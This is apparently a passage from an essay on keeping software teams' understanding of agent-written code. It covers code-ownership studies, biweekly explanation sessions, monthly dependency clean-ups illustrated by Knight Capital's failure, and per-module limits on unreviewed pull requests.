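There is evidence that clear code ownership helps, though all of it predates agents. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, found that components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with many minor contributors, each responsible for under 5% of the changes, had more failures. Foucault and colleagues (2014) looked for the same relationship in open-source projects and found it weak or absent. Both studies measured ownership by who wrote the code. If an agent wrote nearly all of a module, its named owner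 may know no more about it than anyone else, so listing an owner in a file does not ensure that someone understands the code.

Regular explanation sessions can show whether the owner, or anybody else, understands the module. Every two weeks, one developer could spend half an hour explaining code they didn't write, without an agent's help during the session. If the module is the revenue report, somebody will probably ask what makes an order "settled". If nobody knows, the group writes the question down and one person finds the answer. For a team of six, each session takes three person-hours.

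The evidence for these sessions is indirect. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who asked for explanations scored well, but they were few and weren't explaining code to colleagues. A team can at least count the questions that nobody could answer, and could hold the sessions less often if there are none after several months.

Duplicates and unused packages need a regular clean-up, perhaps once a month, because nobody has a reason to remove them during other work. In 2005, Knight Capital's developers moved the code that controlled when the old trading function stopped, and they didn't test the function again because nobody used it. Seven years later, the reused switch started the function, which couldn't have happened if somebody had deleted it.

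Clean-ups can also cause failures, as removing pandas would. Each removal should be its own pull request, with the import check before the merge and a staged release after it. Regular clean-ups leave people and agents with less code to misunderstand, but we can't tell from Knight Capital's loss or OpenAI's Friday clean-ups whether they prevent incidents overall.

The shop could also limit how many unreviewed changes pile up. In the earlier example, people reviewed 57 of the week's 120 pull requests, so the other 63 merged unread by anyone but their author. At that rate, the shop would reach a limit of 200 unread changes in a little over three weeks and have to slow down. An explanation session that covers five of them barely reduces the backlog, so the team would have to read more, delete some of the new code or give the agents less to do.

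It makes more sense to limit unread changes separately for each part of the shop than to set one limit for all of it. Payments should have none, while an internal page that is easy to switch off can have quite a few. The nearest example from practice is Meta's daily limits for each of its prepared prompts, but they cap how many changes can merge, not how many remain unread. Any starting number will be a guess, which the explanation sessions can help to correct. If nobody can say what sets the status "settled", too many changes have gone into the reports module unread.
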